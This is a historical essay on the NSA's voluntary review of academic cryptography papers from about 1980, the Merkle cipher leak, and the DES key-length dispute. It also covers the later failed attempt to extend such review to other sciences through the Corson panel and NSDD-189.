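Suppose a mathematician finds a quick way to break a type of cipher machine, without knowing that a foreign ministry uses it. She sends her paper to both a journal and the NSA, which asks her to remove the section that contains the method. The NSA cannot explain why without revealing whose messages it is reading, so it may tell her very little.

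Fred Weingarten had refused to accept unexplained objections like this one when the NSA asked to review grant proposals in 1977. The Study Group allowed for them but let the author appeal to a committee of five. The members would presumably have clearances, so the NSA could tell them about the ministry. If they agreed with the agency, the mathematician still would not know why, but she would know that some people from outside the agency had heard the reason and found it convincing. She could then cut the section or publish it anyway.

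The appeal was a sensible answer to the problem the uncleared group had met in its own work. It was not fully independent, since government officials would choose all five members, but the NSA's appointees would be in the minority. The science adviser's office also had less reason to take the agency's side. As science adviser, Frank Press had received the Justice Department's opinion against licensing papers and had been mediating between the NSA and Commerce.

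An author could ignore every step of the resulting procedure without penalty, so it was not legally a prior restraint, although Johnson calls it "a procedure for prior restraint".

### The case for a trial

All the members except Davida accepted the proposal. Johnson was struck by Hellman's vote in favour, and notes that Inman had lobbied Hellman privately. Hellman had by then come to believe that national security concerns about cryptography were legitimate. He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that in the heat of the controversy he had listened to his ego instead of trying to understand both sides.

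Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Corrigan-Gibbs that this is common. A researcher who has made a breakthrough wants people to know about it, so he is "not a neutral, impartial, disinterested party". That is a good argument for letting someone else read a paper before it is published. The NSA was not disinterested either, so it mattered that the author kept the final decision.

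The trial also placed little burden on authors. The NSA would read a manuscript at the same time as the journal's referees, so a prompt reply need not delay publication. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the agency in much the same way.

Pierce describes mixed results from earlier American experiments with voluntary censorship. In the First World War the government asked reporters to follow rules on military information, but the scheme largely failed because the news appeared in publications that had not joined. In 1954 the Commerce Department tried to discourage businessmen from sending unclassified strategic data abroad, and few took much notice. The Office of Censorship, set up in 1941, did much better. Its narrow code named the types of military information that might help the enemy, and compliance was generally good.

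The Study Group's system had some of the weaknesses of the first scheme, since a foreign cryptographer could publish the same result without ever hearing from the NSA. The agency also could not easily repeat the success of 1941. Wartime editors could see why they should not print the sailing times of troopships, but the NSA could name only broad areas of research, because a precise list of dangerous results would have told foreign governments where their codes were weak.

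### Davida's dissent

Davida wrote a minority report against any restraints, *The Case Against Restraints on Non-governmental Research in Cryptography*. Wallerstein summarises three of his objections.

He argued that it was difficult to separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to real systems. Boak had conceded much the same about mathematics inside the NSA, and the history of RSA supports them both. This would be a nearly decisive objection to a compulsory scheme, because an author could commit a crime by misjudging which category a theorem belonged to. It is a weaker objection to a voluntary scheme, because if the NSA drew the boundary too widely, an author would only submit a paper unnecessarily or decline to submit it.

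Davida also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. He had some reason to, since the NSA had asked the group for a law only months before, and Inman told Congress in 1980 that he still wanted review before publication. Pierce, citing James Bamford's history of the NSA, *The Puzzle Palace*, writes that the agency later threatened to enforce restrictive laws if researchers did not cooperate. But refusing a voluntary system would not have removed that danger, because Inman could have gone back to Congress and said that academics had rejected even that.

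His remaining objection was that the NSA could use the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. The objection proved shrewd. The group had accepted the need for restraint only as a working hypothesis, because it could not test it. Within two decades, the NSA's own historian, Johnson, presented this assumption as a finding, writing in his official history that the majority "concluded that controls would be necessary when national security was involved".

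### The NSA's complaints

The NSA was not satisfied either. Wallerstein reports that it disliked the precedent the arrangement set, but he does not explain further. Presumably the agency thought that agreeing to ask for papers would make it hard to demand them later. Davida, by contrast, expected the arrangement to make compulsion easier. The NSA's worry was perhaps better founded, since a government that wanted a compulsory law would have to explain why the voluntary system had failed, which would require pointing to a paper that had done real damage.

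Its other complaint was that the NSA's objections would come too late. When an author sends a paper to the NSA and a journal on the same day, the journal's editor passes copies to referees, some of whom may be abroad, so several strangers have read the result by the time the agency objects. The Study Group's system had no waiting period to prevent this. The Foundation had included one in Adleman's grant, which required him to wait up to 60 days for a review before he circulated anything sensitive.

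The NSA worried most that the arrangement might let through a "blockbuster" paper, one that reported a radical breakthrough. The agency thought this was becoming more likely as companies took an interest and more researchers entered the field. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 papers, but a long run of harmless papers offered little assurance that the next would be harmless too.

Reading papers before publication would have only partly helped the NSA. Researchers talk about their results before they write them up, especially the most important ones. The NSA would also have had to recognise an important result when it read one. Its reviewers had seen nothing alarming in Rivest's grant proposal, and a reviewer with twice as long to read might have made the same mistake.

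The NSA nevertheless accepted the system tentatively. In April 1982 Lincoln Faurer, who had succeeded Inman as director, wrote to the American Mathematical Society explaining how it would work. The proposal bound neither authors nor the NSA, so the agency could still request secrecy orders, comment on grants and argue for a new law.

Pierce wanted such a law, but a narrower one than the NSA had proposed. He thought applying ITAR to cryptography papers was unconstitutional, partly because ITAR did not guarantee judicial review of each restraint. A statute could provide for that review, but under the voluntary system an author who gave in to a request had no order to challenge in court.

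## What the review did, and whether the feared harm followed

By 1982 the NSA had read about 46 papers under the voluntary system and judged that only two had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how they resolved both cases. He does not say what the two papers were about or whether the authors cut anything.

Forty-six papers was a respectable number for a voluntary scheme, since cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 a year. But the review began too late to affect the research that had alarmed the agency, because Diffie and Hellman's paper and the RSA cipher had already been published.

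In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman, Cynthia Beck, said the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received, according to Markoff's *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (1989) in the *New York Times*. The remaining 7 per cent is a slightly higher rate than two in 46. Without a total, we can't tell how many papers that was. It is also unclear whether the agency wanted to stop them or only change a paragraph.

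Five years later, a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery looked at the system again and found that the NSA had made few requests (Landau, Kent and colleagues, *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*, 1994). The agency had suggested minor changes to some papers, and authors had at times agreed not to publish. The panel concluded that the review had not chilled research in the long term. Its members included Whitfield Diffie and an assistant to the NSA's director, which makes the conclusion more believable than if either side had reached it alone. But the panel did not identify the withheld papers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were dangerous, important or neither. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) repeats the panel's finding and cites its report, so it is not independent evidence.

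Markoff wrote that some mathematicians stayed out of the system because they saw it as a threat to the free exchange of ideas. Others thought the government's concerns were relevant and the arrangement workable, and many universities and company laboratories cooperated. George Davida, who had voted against the system, told Markoff that the NSA had "bullied the academic community". Nobody seems to have counted the authors who declined, which would have been hard because they only had to send their papers to journals as usual.

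### Ralph Merkle's ciphers at Xerox

The best-known failed attempt to hold back a paper involved Ralph Merkle, one of the two students who had let Hellman present their work at Cornell in 1977. By 1989 he worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where he had designed the ciphers Khufu and Khafre.

Merkle wanted encryption that ran quickly on ordinary computers. DES was designed for special chips, which can look up eight small tables at once, while a program has to look them up one after another. Merkle estimated that this made DES in software five to ten times slower than an equally secure cipher designed for software.

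Khufu splits a 64-bit block of the message into two halves and then repeats a few simple steps:

1. Take the last eight bits of the left half and use them to pick one of 256 entries in a table.
2. Combine that entry with the right half by exclusive or (XOR), which writes a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree.
3. Rotate the left half so that the next round will use fresh bits.
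4. Swap the halves and start again.

Merkle suggested 16 rounds for normal use. The program computes the tables in advance from the user's secret key. That key could be up to 512 bits long, compared with 56 for DES. Every lookup depends on the one before, so a small change in the message soon affects the whole block. His design could encrypt four to eight million bits a second on a Sun workstation of the time.

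The NSA never publicly explained what it disliked about the paper. A fast software cipher would have been an obvious worry, because anyone can copy a program for free. Markoff adds that Merkle discussed the design of lookup tables like those used in DES, a subject on which the agency had restricted publication.

On 28 June 1989 John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, mentioned rumours of the new ciphers in a post on the discussion network Usenet, *Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems*. On 13 July he posted *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*. He wrote that Merkle had telephoned him that day to say that Xerox would not let Merkle submit the paper to a journal. Gilmore already had a copy. According to Markoff, one of the colleagues Merkle had asked to review the paper had passed it on.

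Gilmore offered to sell copies to anyone who sent him $10. The arms export rules exempted published information, so he argued that the paper could now be exported legally. About twenty minutes later he posted the full text, which went to more than 8,000 sites around the world. The exemption had not clearly protected a new result its author was about to present. Gilmore avoided this problem by publishing first and claiming the exemption afterwards. Markoff reported that Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox said it would not sue him.

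The participants disagreed about why Xerox had held the paper back. Gilmore said a division of Xerox sold a lot to the NSA, which had threatened to take its business away. Xerox executives said the agency had reviewed the paper and preferred that it not appear, but William Spencer, the company's vice president for research, said the decision "had nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure". Beck said the NSA had no record of reviewing the paper.

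Xerox had shown the paper to the government while seeking a licence to export a program, so NSA staff may have seen it through the licensing process. In that case, Beck could have been right that it never went through the voluntary review. Gilmore's story of a threat is second-hand, and Merkle would not discuss the affair with Markoff. But Xerox could have been swayed without a threat, just by learning what a large customer preferred.

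The Public Cryptography Study Group had given authors the final say over their papers. Merkle apparently wanted to publish, but his employer had the final say, and an appeal to the group's committee of five would have been little use to him. He still objected when Gilmore released the paper, and wrote to the sites that had received it to say he disagreed with its release.

The case also confirmed one of the NSA's complaints about the review. The agency had warned that reviewers would have copies of a paper before the NSA could object, and one reviewer's copy was enough to make the spread of Merkle's ciphers impossible to control.

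### How the review ended

In 2014 Admiral Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review had lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because of an explosion in the uses of cryptography. But accounts written at the time indicate that it lasted longer. Landau and colleagues described it as still running in 1994, fourteen years after it began as a two-year experiment, and the National Research Council wrote in 1996 that it remained in effect.

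Inman had left the NSA long before and may have misremembered. More probably, the agency never formally abolished the system, but a growing number of authors ignored it. When the trial began, the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. A custom can survive in such a group because everyone knows who is following it, but this one was much less likely to last once banks, software companies and telephone makers were hiring people to work on encryption.

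### Whether foreign messages became harder to read

Inman also told Corrigan-Gibbs that the harm was less dramatic than he had feared. The academics' ideas caught on much more slowly than he expected, so foreign traffic was less encrypted than the agency had projected. Many good systems came on the market, but he said "there was no demand" for them outside governments.

By 1987 this was true of public-key products as well as older types. A company founded by RSA's inventors was selling a package for about $250 to protect electronic mail and spreadsheets, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987).

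Inman's explanation only partly addresses the NSA's original fear. In 1978 the agency's staff had worried most about foreign governments, especially in the Third World, and weak demand from private buyers is little evidence of what those governments bought. His remark that less foreign traffic was encrypted is relevant, but he gave no figures.

Davida had a different explanation for the slow spread. He told Markoff that the NSA had fought efforts to build an American encryption industry, and that as a result the country led the world in cryptographic research but had "no products". That was an exaggeration, since the NSA had certified more than 400 products using DES by 1986, according to the National Research Council. But companies generally could not export products with strong encryption. If foreign governments were slow to improve their codes, controls on equipment may be part of the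 reason. The review of papers probably contributed little, since it had altered or stopped very few of them.

Using a good cipher also doesn't guarantee secrecy. Hellman pointed out to Corrigan-Gibbs that people who try to use one often choose bad keys or make other mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages.

Boak had explained in his 1981 lectures that an eavesdropper needs far more than a cipher's design. He also has to know who uses it, where they are, which frequencies they transmit on and what they talk about, and then assemble people and equipment, which can all take years. A published paper could supply only a small part of this. But Boak's point also supports the NSA's case for caution, because he thought a new system that took an opponent completely by surprise might be safe for years even if it had a fatal flaw. A government that read about cryptography and replaced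 its machines could therefore have set the agency's work back by years, even if its new cipher was weak.

Bomgardner, writing for the NSA's own history centre, says that despite the worry "the cryptologic world did not end" and the agency went on doing its job, often with help from academics such as Diffie. The article celebrates Diffie's election to the NSA's Hall of Honor in 2020, so it would be an unlikely place to report lost intelligence. But the agency would hardly have honoured a man it still blamed for a disaster.

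None of this measures whether publication did harm. To measure that, someone would have to list the foreign codes that the NSA could read in 1976, find out which of them it later lost, and work out why. That information is secret, if anyone has collected it. Even with the list, it would be hard to separate the effect of a journal article from that of a good salesman, a spy or a newspaper story about the dispute. The lack of a known disaster is only weak evidence that none happened, because the agency would have had good reason to hide one.

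Inman's testimony is still the best available. He had warned of serious dangers as director, so he had no obvious reason to understate them later.

Corrigan-Gibbs asked Inman whether he would make the same decisions again. Inman said he would have cared less about the agency's ability to collect intelligence and more about how quickly the researchers could produce systems to protect companies' information as well as the government's. He gave the theft of F-35 fighter designs as an example.

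Better encryption alone might not have stopped that theft, since someone who breaks into a computer can often steal the keys or take files before anyone encrypts them. Landau and colleagues give two earlier cases in which it would have helped more directly. In the 1970s, Soviet intelligence spent several years listening to thousands of conversations that IBM's executives held over the company's private microwave network. An Alaskan oil company kept narrowly losing lease auctions because a competitor had tapped the line between the oil company's computers in Alaska and Texas. The Soviet eavesdropping took place at about the time the NSA was looking for ways to restrain Hellman, who had warned that weak commercial cryptography was itself a danger to national security.

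### The difficulty of picking the important paper

Boak's doubts about public-key cryptography in 1981 suggest how hard it was for a reviewer to recognise an important result. He told newcomers that factoring large numbers was a centuries-old puzzle, but that he saw no sign that many good minds had worked on it, and that the NSA had not "go[ne] all out against it" either. The security of RSA therefore rested on a problem that somebody might yet solve.

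This was a reasonable worry, and it soon proved correct about RSA's main rival. Merkle and Hellman had proposed a public-key cipher based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which of a set of weights add up to a given total. The owner starts with weights that are each heavier than all the earlier ones combined, such as 2, 3, 6 and 12. She then multiplies each by a number such as 17, divides by another such as 31, and publishes the remainders, which here are 3, 20, 9 and 18.

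To send her the bits 1011, a correspondent adds the first, third and fourth published weights and sends the total, 30. She multiplies 30 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and gets a remainder of 20. She can then easily work out which of her original weights add up to 20. The total must include the 12, the remaining 8 must include the 6, and that leaves the 2. These are the first, third and fourth weights, so the message was 1011. An eavesdropper has to find which of the published weights add up to 30, and with a long enough list this seemed hopeless.

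Merkle challenged other cryptographers to break the cipher. Adi Shamir did so in 1982. Leonard Adleman then used Shamir's method to break an example on an Apple II home computer, but RSA remained unbroken.

A security reviewer in 1978 would have had about as much reason to suppress the knapsack cipher as RSA. But the knapsack cipher was insecure, and a foreign government that adopted it would have helped the NSA read its messages. The agency would have had more reason to suppress Shamir's 1982 paper, which showed that the cipher could be broken and gave everyone reason to stop using it.

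People outside the agency misjudged the subject too. Merkle proposed a form of public-key cryptography in 1974 for a computer science course at Berkeley, but his professor found the description badly muddled. Merkle sent a version to a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery. According to a web page titled *first public key paper*, an expert referee advised against publishing it because it was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". The referee also warned that sending information about keys in the clear was extremely dangerous, although the invention was meant to make this safe. The journal did not print the paper until April 1978, according to a note to Merkle's *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels* (1974).

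### Two secret discoveries

The British discovery of public-key cryptography shows that secrecy may delay other researchers only briefly. James Ellis of GCHQ had the idea in 1970 and showed it was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found a version of RSA in 1973, and a top-secret 1974 paper by Malcolm Williamson described a way for two people to agree on a key.

Williamson's method is the one that Diffie and Hellman later published. In a small example, two people openly agree on the numbers 11 and 2. One of them secretly chooses 3, raises 2 to that power and announces the remainder after division by 11, which is 8. The other secretly chooses 4 and announces 5, the remainder of 16. Each then raises the number received to his own secret power:

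5³ = 125 = 11 × 11 + 4

8⁴ = 4,096 = 372 × 11 + 4

Both get 4, which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper has heard 11, 2, 8 and 5. To find the key, he would need to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 8 or 5 when divided by 11. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody has published a practical way to do it with very large, well-chosen ones.

In June 1976 Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea at a conference, without a practical way to carry it out. Ellis wrote in a classified paper that July that the two had little idea how to find one. According to Bomgardner, they had found it within a month. RSA followed in 1977, so outsiders had matched all the British work within about seven years of Ellis's first idea. They matched Williamson's part of it in two years.

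The other secret, differential cryptanalysis, lasted much longer. It is a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages and studying how the differences between them change. Suppose a cipher takes three bits, XORs them with a secret key, looks up the result in the public table below, and XORs the entry with a second secret key.

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
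|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 011 | 110 | 000 | 101 | 111 | 001 | 100 | 010 |

An attacker gets the cipher to encrypt 010 and 011, which differ only in the last bit. The first key changes both messages in the same way, so they still differ only in the last bit when they reach the table. The second key does not change the difference between the table's two outputs. If the inputs to the table began with 0, the outputs differ by 101 (011 and 110, or 000 and 101). If they began with 1, the outputs differ by 110. The attacker can therefore tell which half of the table the cipher used. Because both messages began with 0, this gives him the first bit of the first key.

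DES repeats a more complicated version of these steps 16 times. An attacker can predict the differences only with a certain probability and needs a great many pairs of messages. A designer who knows about the attack can choose tables that make the predictions as unreliable as possible.

The National Research Council reports that some of the changes the NSA suggested to DES appear to have strengthened it against this attack, which was not widely known at the time. Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed in 1994 that IBM's DES team had independently discovered the attack by 1974 and withheld it after discussions with the NSA. The reasons for choosing the tables stayed secret, and publishing those reasons would have given outsiders a strong hint about the attack. In 1989 Merkle was still complaining about the secrecy and wrote that DES had so far resisted all public attack. Landau and colleagues wrote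 in 1994 that attacks faster than trying every key had begun to threaten DES only recently.

It is not obvious why this secret lasted so much longer, but one likely reason is that fewer people could have found it. Many people wanted a way to send keys to strangers, and that problem was easy to state. Merkle and the Stanford pair had started on it separately. Finding a new attack on DES, however, took specialised skill that few people outside government had in the 1970s. The strengthened tables may also have hidden the attack, since anyone who thought of it and tried it on DES would have had disappointing results.

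GCHQ's silence did not slow Diffie and Hellman. The DES case is more encouraging for an agency that wants outsiders to withhold their findings, because IBM kept quiet about an attack its own staff had discovered. But IBM was a single company already working with the NSA on the cipher, and its silence could keep the attack secret only while nobody else found and published it.

### A shorter key instead of a suppressed paper

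Corrigan-Gibbs argues that, after losing the public argument over papers, the NSA relied more on two things it could control much better, research money and national standards. It had already used its influence over standards before Meyer wrote his letter, when it bargained IBM down to a 56-bit key for DES. (IBM's original design had used 128 bits, by the National Research Council's account.)

The 256-fold steps between the key lengths that the two sides discussed matter most to someone who can afford to try every key. A machine that tested a million million keys a second would need the following times to try them all:

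- 48 bits: less than five minutes
- 56 bits: about 20 hours
- 64 bits: about seven months

Few organisations could have built such a machine in 1977. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim had been to protect people and companies against anyone except a country that made a dedicated effort to break codes. A 56-bit key fits that aim fairly well. So do the stronger tables, which blocked a clever attack that a rival with little money might have discovered, but left the expensive one open. Boak told his 1981 audience that the NSA still knew no way into DES except trying every key. By then the agency's director had endorsed DES for some classified messages, so the agency evidently did not think the cipher was worthless.

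A standard could influence products that a review of papers would not have affected. Corrigan-Gibbs explains that manufacturers hesitate to use a cipher that is not in the national standards because their customers want equipment that works with everyone else's. Academics remained free to publish a better design, and Diffie and Hellman campaigned publicly for a stronger DES, but most of the industry built the official version. Landau and colleagues believed that DES had become the most widely used cipher in the world, apart perhaps from pay-television scramblers.

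The same key length also limited how well American banks were protected, and they could not easily switch to another cipher once they had bought the equipment. In the mid-1980s the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and instead support secret designs built into hardware. Banks and others worried about the cost of replacing their equipment. Partly for this reason, Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the civilian Bureau of Standards responsible for protecting unclassified government data and gave the NSA an advisory role.

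The NSA nevertheless designed the next important standard, a method for digital signatures. The Bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed it in 1991. Many companies were already using RSA for signatures, but RSA can also encrypt messages, and the government wanted a method that could not. After critics objected that the first version's 512-bit key was too short, the government allowed keys of up to 1,024 bits. It adopted the standard in May 1994.

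## The attempt to extend the cryptography model to other sciences

By January 1982 Inman had left the NSA and was deputy director of the CIA. On 7 January he told the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that researchers in other fields should let intelligence agencies review their work, as cryptographers had begun to do. He predicted that if they refused, there would be a "tidal wave" of public outrage, followed by laws much more restrictive than a voluntary system.

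Inman named computer hardware and software, other electronics, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing procedures, according to a *Washington Post* story reposted in *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (Gilmore, 1994). Daniel Schwartz, who until recently had been the NSA's chief counsel, said the agency had by then read about 25 cryptography papers and found no problem in any of them. This suggested that authors could accept the review, but it didn't show that the review had protected anything.

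The proposal also reflected a different fear from the NSA's worry in the 1970s that foreign governments would improve their codes. Inman now said that most of the new technology in the Soviet military build-up came from the United States, and almost any branch of engineering might contribute to the build-up.

The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) describes four trends that had alarmed officials. The American lead in some military technologies seemed to be shrinking. Weapons relied more on advanced science, so researchers were closer to military applications than they may have intended. More of the technology also had civilian uses, and companies were paying for research that the government did not control. Finally, the détente of the 1970s had expanded trade and scientific exchanges with communist countries.

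### Inman's proposal and Carey's reply

In *Classifying Science*, printed in *Aviation Week* in February 1982, Inman argued that peer review should consider potential harm to the nation, both before research started and before publication. He cited the Public Cryptography Study Group as an example, but that group had recommended reviewing only finished manuscripts. Screening research before it began was closer to what the NSA had wanted from the National Science Foundation, and such screening had not caught RSA.

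Inman pointed out that academics accepted limits on publication when a company paid for their research and wanted to protect its trade secrets. He could not see why commercial interests should rank above national security. This is a fair reply to the claim that secrecy is never acceptable in science. But a company restricts only the research it pays for, and a scientist can turn down its money, whereas Inman was also concerned about researchers who had no connection with the government.

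He also responded to the complaint that the government had not made its case for secrecy. He wrote that the reasons for secrecy were often more sensitive than the research itself, but that congressional committees could now examine them behind closed doors. That might work for a general policy, but a committee seems unlikely to do it for each paper on lasers.

William Carey, the association's executive officer, replied on the same pages. He expected CIA staff to search proposals for key words and impose secrecy on that basis alone. He thought leading scientists could tell better than officials when their ideas touched on national security. That was doubtful, at least in cryptography, where no professor could know which foreign codes the NSA was reading. Carey allowed that cryptology might be a special case. He wrote that if the government wanted to treat it as "born classified", it should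 argue for that before Congress.

Inman soon softened his position slightly. *Inman Repeats Warning on U.S. Technology* (Hilts, 1982) reports that on 29 March he told two House subcommittees that scientific papers were only a "very small part of the problem". He regretted the phrase about a tidal wave and said he had been trying to "goad" scientists into acting before the government did. But he repeated his warning that restrictions might follow within 18 months. He expected the Soviets to put more effort into other sources as the government stopped more of their espionage.

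### What the Corson panel found

The National Academies appointed a panel of 19 people under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. Its members included a former director of the NSA, a former under secretary of defence, university presidents and executives of technology companies. Another member was Richard Atkinson, who as head of the National Science Foundation had suggested that the NSA fund cryptography research.

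Unlike the cryptographers' Study Group, Corson's panel had security clearances. Corson wrote in his 1983 article *What price security?* that all 19 members could see secret material and six could attend briefings at the highest level. They could therefore ask the intelligence agencies for their evidence. The panel reported its unanimous conclusions in September 1982.

Inman had given the best-known figures in May, in the *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman* (1982) to a Senate subcommittee. He said that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily useful Western technology the Soviet Union acquired. Most of the rest came through legal purchases and open publications, or through other Soviet organisations such as the trade ministry. Only "a small percentage" came from direct exchanges between scientists and students.

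These figures do not show how much came from academic papers. Inman's small percentage covered direct exchanges, and he counted open publications separately. The intelligence services also collected some open documents themselves. The panel's report applied the phrase to communications involving scientists and students in general, a broader claim than Inman had made to the Senate. But his concession in March did cover papers, so the panel was probably right overall.

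The examples the agencies gave the panel support this picture. In microelectronics, the Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of pieces of equipment for preparing silicon wafers, including furnaces, crystal pullers and polishing units. Someone reading a physics journal might learn what such a machine does but would still have to build one.

To prove that open research had helped the Soviet military, an analyst would have to show that the Soviets sought a piece of information, obtained it, absorbed it into their own technology and built a better weapon as a result. The National Academies panel found good evidence that the Soviets sought information and some well-documented cases in which they obtained it, but none of those cases involved open scientific communication. Evidence about whether they absorbed the information or built better weapons with it was patchy for every channel of transfer.

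After a closer look, the six members with the highest clearances, including Deutch and Killian, reported in their *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (1982) that nearly all the specific evidence about universities concerned Soviet bloc visitors who had abused their stay. Some had studied subjects outside their agreed field or tried to evade travel restrictions, and in one or two incidents a visitor had clearly done illegal intelligence work. Officials also found it suspicious when a visitor spent too much time in the library, a standard that the six said would make most American researchers seem suspect on their own campuses.

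A government committee already screened proposed exchanges. It formally reviewed about 7 per cent of them and thought that about a third of those, or roughly 2 per cent of the total, posed significant problems. Usually it suggested changes to the visitor's programme or itinerary, and the visit went ahead.

An obvious weakness of the panel's finding is that analysts may have found few losses through universities partly because they had not looked for many. The agencies had concentrated on larger losses, and the committee responsible for studying the whole problem had existed only since late 1981. But the agencies wanted the panel to take the threat seriously and could show its members secret evidence, so they would have had good reason to present any serious case they knew of. The lack of such evidence is therefore more informative than the lack of a known disaster in cryptography, where nobody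 outside the government could ask to see evidence of losses.

### Why a paper was worth less than a visit

The National Academies panel explained the finding partly by distinguishing published results from know-how, the practical skill of making something work. A paper on a semiconductor may describe how a material behaves without giving the many steps needed to manufacture a reliable chip from it. A visitor learns those steps by working in a laboratory for months beside people who know them. The panel therefore worried more about long visits to certain projects than about journals or conference talks.

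The Soviet system also made poor use of papers. Its weapons designers were conservative, and secrecy separated them from the scientists best able to understand foreign research. Deutch and colleagues thought perhaps 100,000 people were sorting unclassified Western technical material, but doubted this was an effective way to speed up technology transfer.

This explanation doesn't fit cryptography well, because a programmer could build RSA from the written description. The panel's evidence about Soviet factories is therefore of little use in judging whether the NSA had been right to worry about Hellman and Rivest. It does weaken the case for treating lasers and microelectronics like cryptography.

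The panel preferred what it called "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. American companies and weapons laboratories could turn new science into products faster than their Soviet counterparts, so the country could share its research and still stay ahead. In the early 1950s, the free spread of information about transistors had greatly stimulated the American electronics and computer industries. Secrecy would also slow research at home by making it harder for scientists to learn from one another and correct mistakes.

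This argument depends on the United States being better at using new knowledge. The panel noted that some people thought the Soviet Union might catch up because it redesigned its weapons more often and could introduce new technology sooner, but the panel had not been able to examine that possibility. The advice would also be less reassuring to a government whose rival manufactured faster.

### The four tests

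The panel recommended no limits on access or communication in any area of university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

1. It was developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application was short.
2. It had identifiable direct military applications, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term. (The executive summary has "benefit" in place of "advantage".)
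4. The United States was the only source of information about it, or any friendly countries that could also supply it had controls at least as secure.

Few subjects would meet the panel's criteria for restriction. Research on monoclonal antibodies was moving quickly, but the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamics was useful for aircraft and missiles, but the field was mature and changed too slowly to give the Soviets much advantage soon. The panel's main example of a field that might meet the criteria was part of microelectronics, where university research could merge directly into manufacturing.

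Even then, officials could not simply stop a paper. If the research would clearly lead to military products in a short time, the panel said the government should consider classifying it. Otherwise the panel would allow two restrictions, both written into the research contract beforehand. Officials could bar citizens of certain countries from working on the project, though not from taking classes or entering the building. They could also ask to see specified manuscripts, and would have 60 days to seek changes.

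Adleman's 1980 grant had required him to withhold sensitive results during a review. Under the panel's version, an author would send the manuscript to the publisher and the government at the same time, and the university would keep the right to publish. The government would still have more power than the university because, as Corson admitted, it could classify the research or cancel the contract. The panel wanted officials to keep a regular count of the restrictions, which would have let later critics see how often they were used.

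The panel did not apply its tests to cryptography, the one science that already had a review system, but cryptography would probably not have qualified for the panel's restrictions. It was developing quickly and had direct military uses, but it would have had trouble with the third test because the NSA's G Group had been more worried about the Third World, which that test left out. The fourth test would have become harder to pass as researchers abroad published more.

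That may count against the tests as much as against the NSA. The panel acknowledged that it had concentrated on the Soviet Union and that problems with the Third World might eventually become more important. A test designed around one rival can miss the country that would benefit from a paper.

### Why cryptography was unusual

The panel concluded that the NSA's voluntary system was "unlikely to be applicable" elsewhere, but recommended considering it in future cases where the right conditions existed. Wallerstein's history of the cryptography dispute, an appendix to the panel's report, describes what those conditions had been. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom were working colleagues, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA was technically competent and used cryptography itself, and few of the papers would have interfered with its mission.

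Each of these conditions made the review easier. The agency could contact nearly everyone in the field and read most of what they wrote. Its staff understood the mathematics and knew which ciphers mattered to the agency. Because the agency rarely objected, a researcher who sent in a paper could expect to get it back unchanged.

An optics conference in San Diego in August 1982 showed how different other fields were from cryptography. The programme had 626 papers, more than cryptographers would have produced in six years. Days before the conference, the Defense Department told many of the speakers that their unclassified talks might violate their contracts or export rules. Soviet and East European visitors were attending, and officials feared that papers on subjects such as laser communications had military value. Speakers withdrew over 150 papers.

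The authorities were officially making much the same threat that Joseph Meyer had made over the Cornell symposium five years earlier. Their legal position was stronger, since most of the papers came from government employees or from work that the Defense Department had funded. But this also made the late intervention harder to excuse, because the department's own funding officers could have read the papers months before. Corson later wrote that many of the papers would apparently receive clearance and appear in the published proceedings.

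An atmospheric physicist named Sakai was one of the researchers affected. According to *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, a newspaper article, the government had funded his research but not classified it, and his university required all results to circulate freely.

No agency had the role in lasers or microelectronics that the NSA had in cryptography. The Pentagon had a list of militarily critical technologies, but it was about 700 pages long. Corson complained that the list was secret even though it was meant to guide the export rules, so people could face heavy fines under rules whose basis they couldn't see. The list also included ordinary industrial techniques, such as ways of making certain magnets. Corson wanted the government to build "high walls around narrow areas" and to define those areas in terms everyone could understand.

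### The 1985 directive

Scientific societies also resisted. In *Controls on Sensitive Research*, a report from the period, several of their presidents promised not to sponsor closed or restricted sessions at meetings.

On 21 September 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive set a policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and excluded proprietary research and industrial development. If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research at a university, the government was to classify it. If the research was not classified, officials could restrict how scientists conducted or reported it only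 as existing statutes allowed.

The directive went further in protecting open research than Corson's panel, which would have permitted a 60-day review for a few unclassified subjects. Under the directive, officials could restrict a result only if they judged it dangerous enough to classify.

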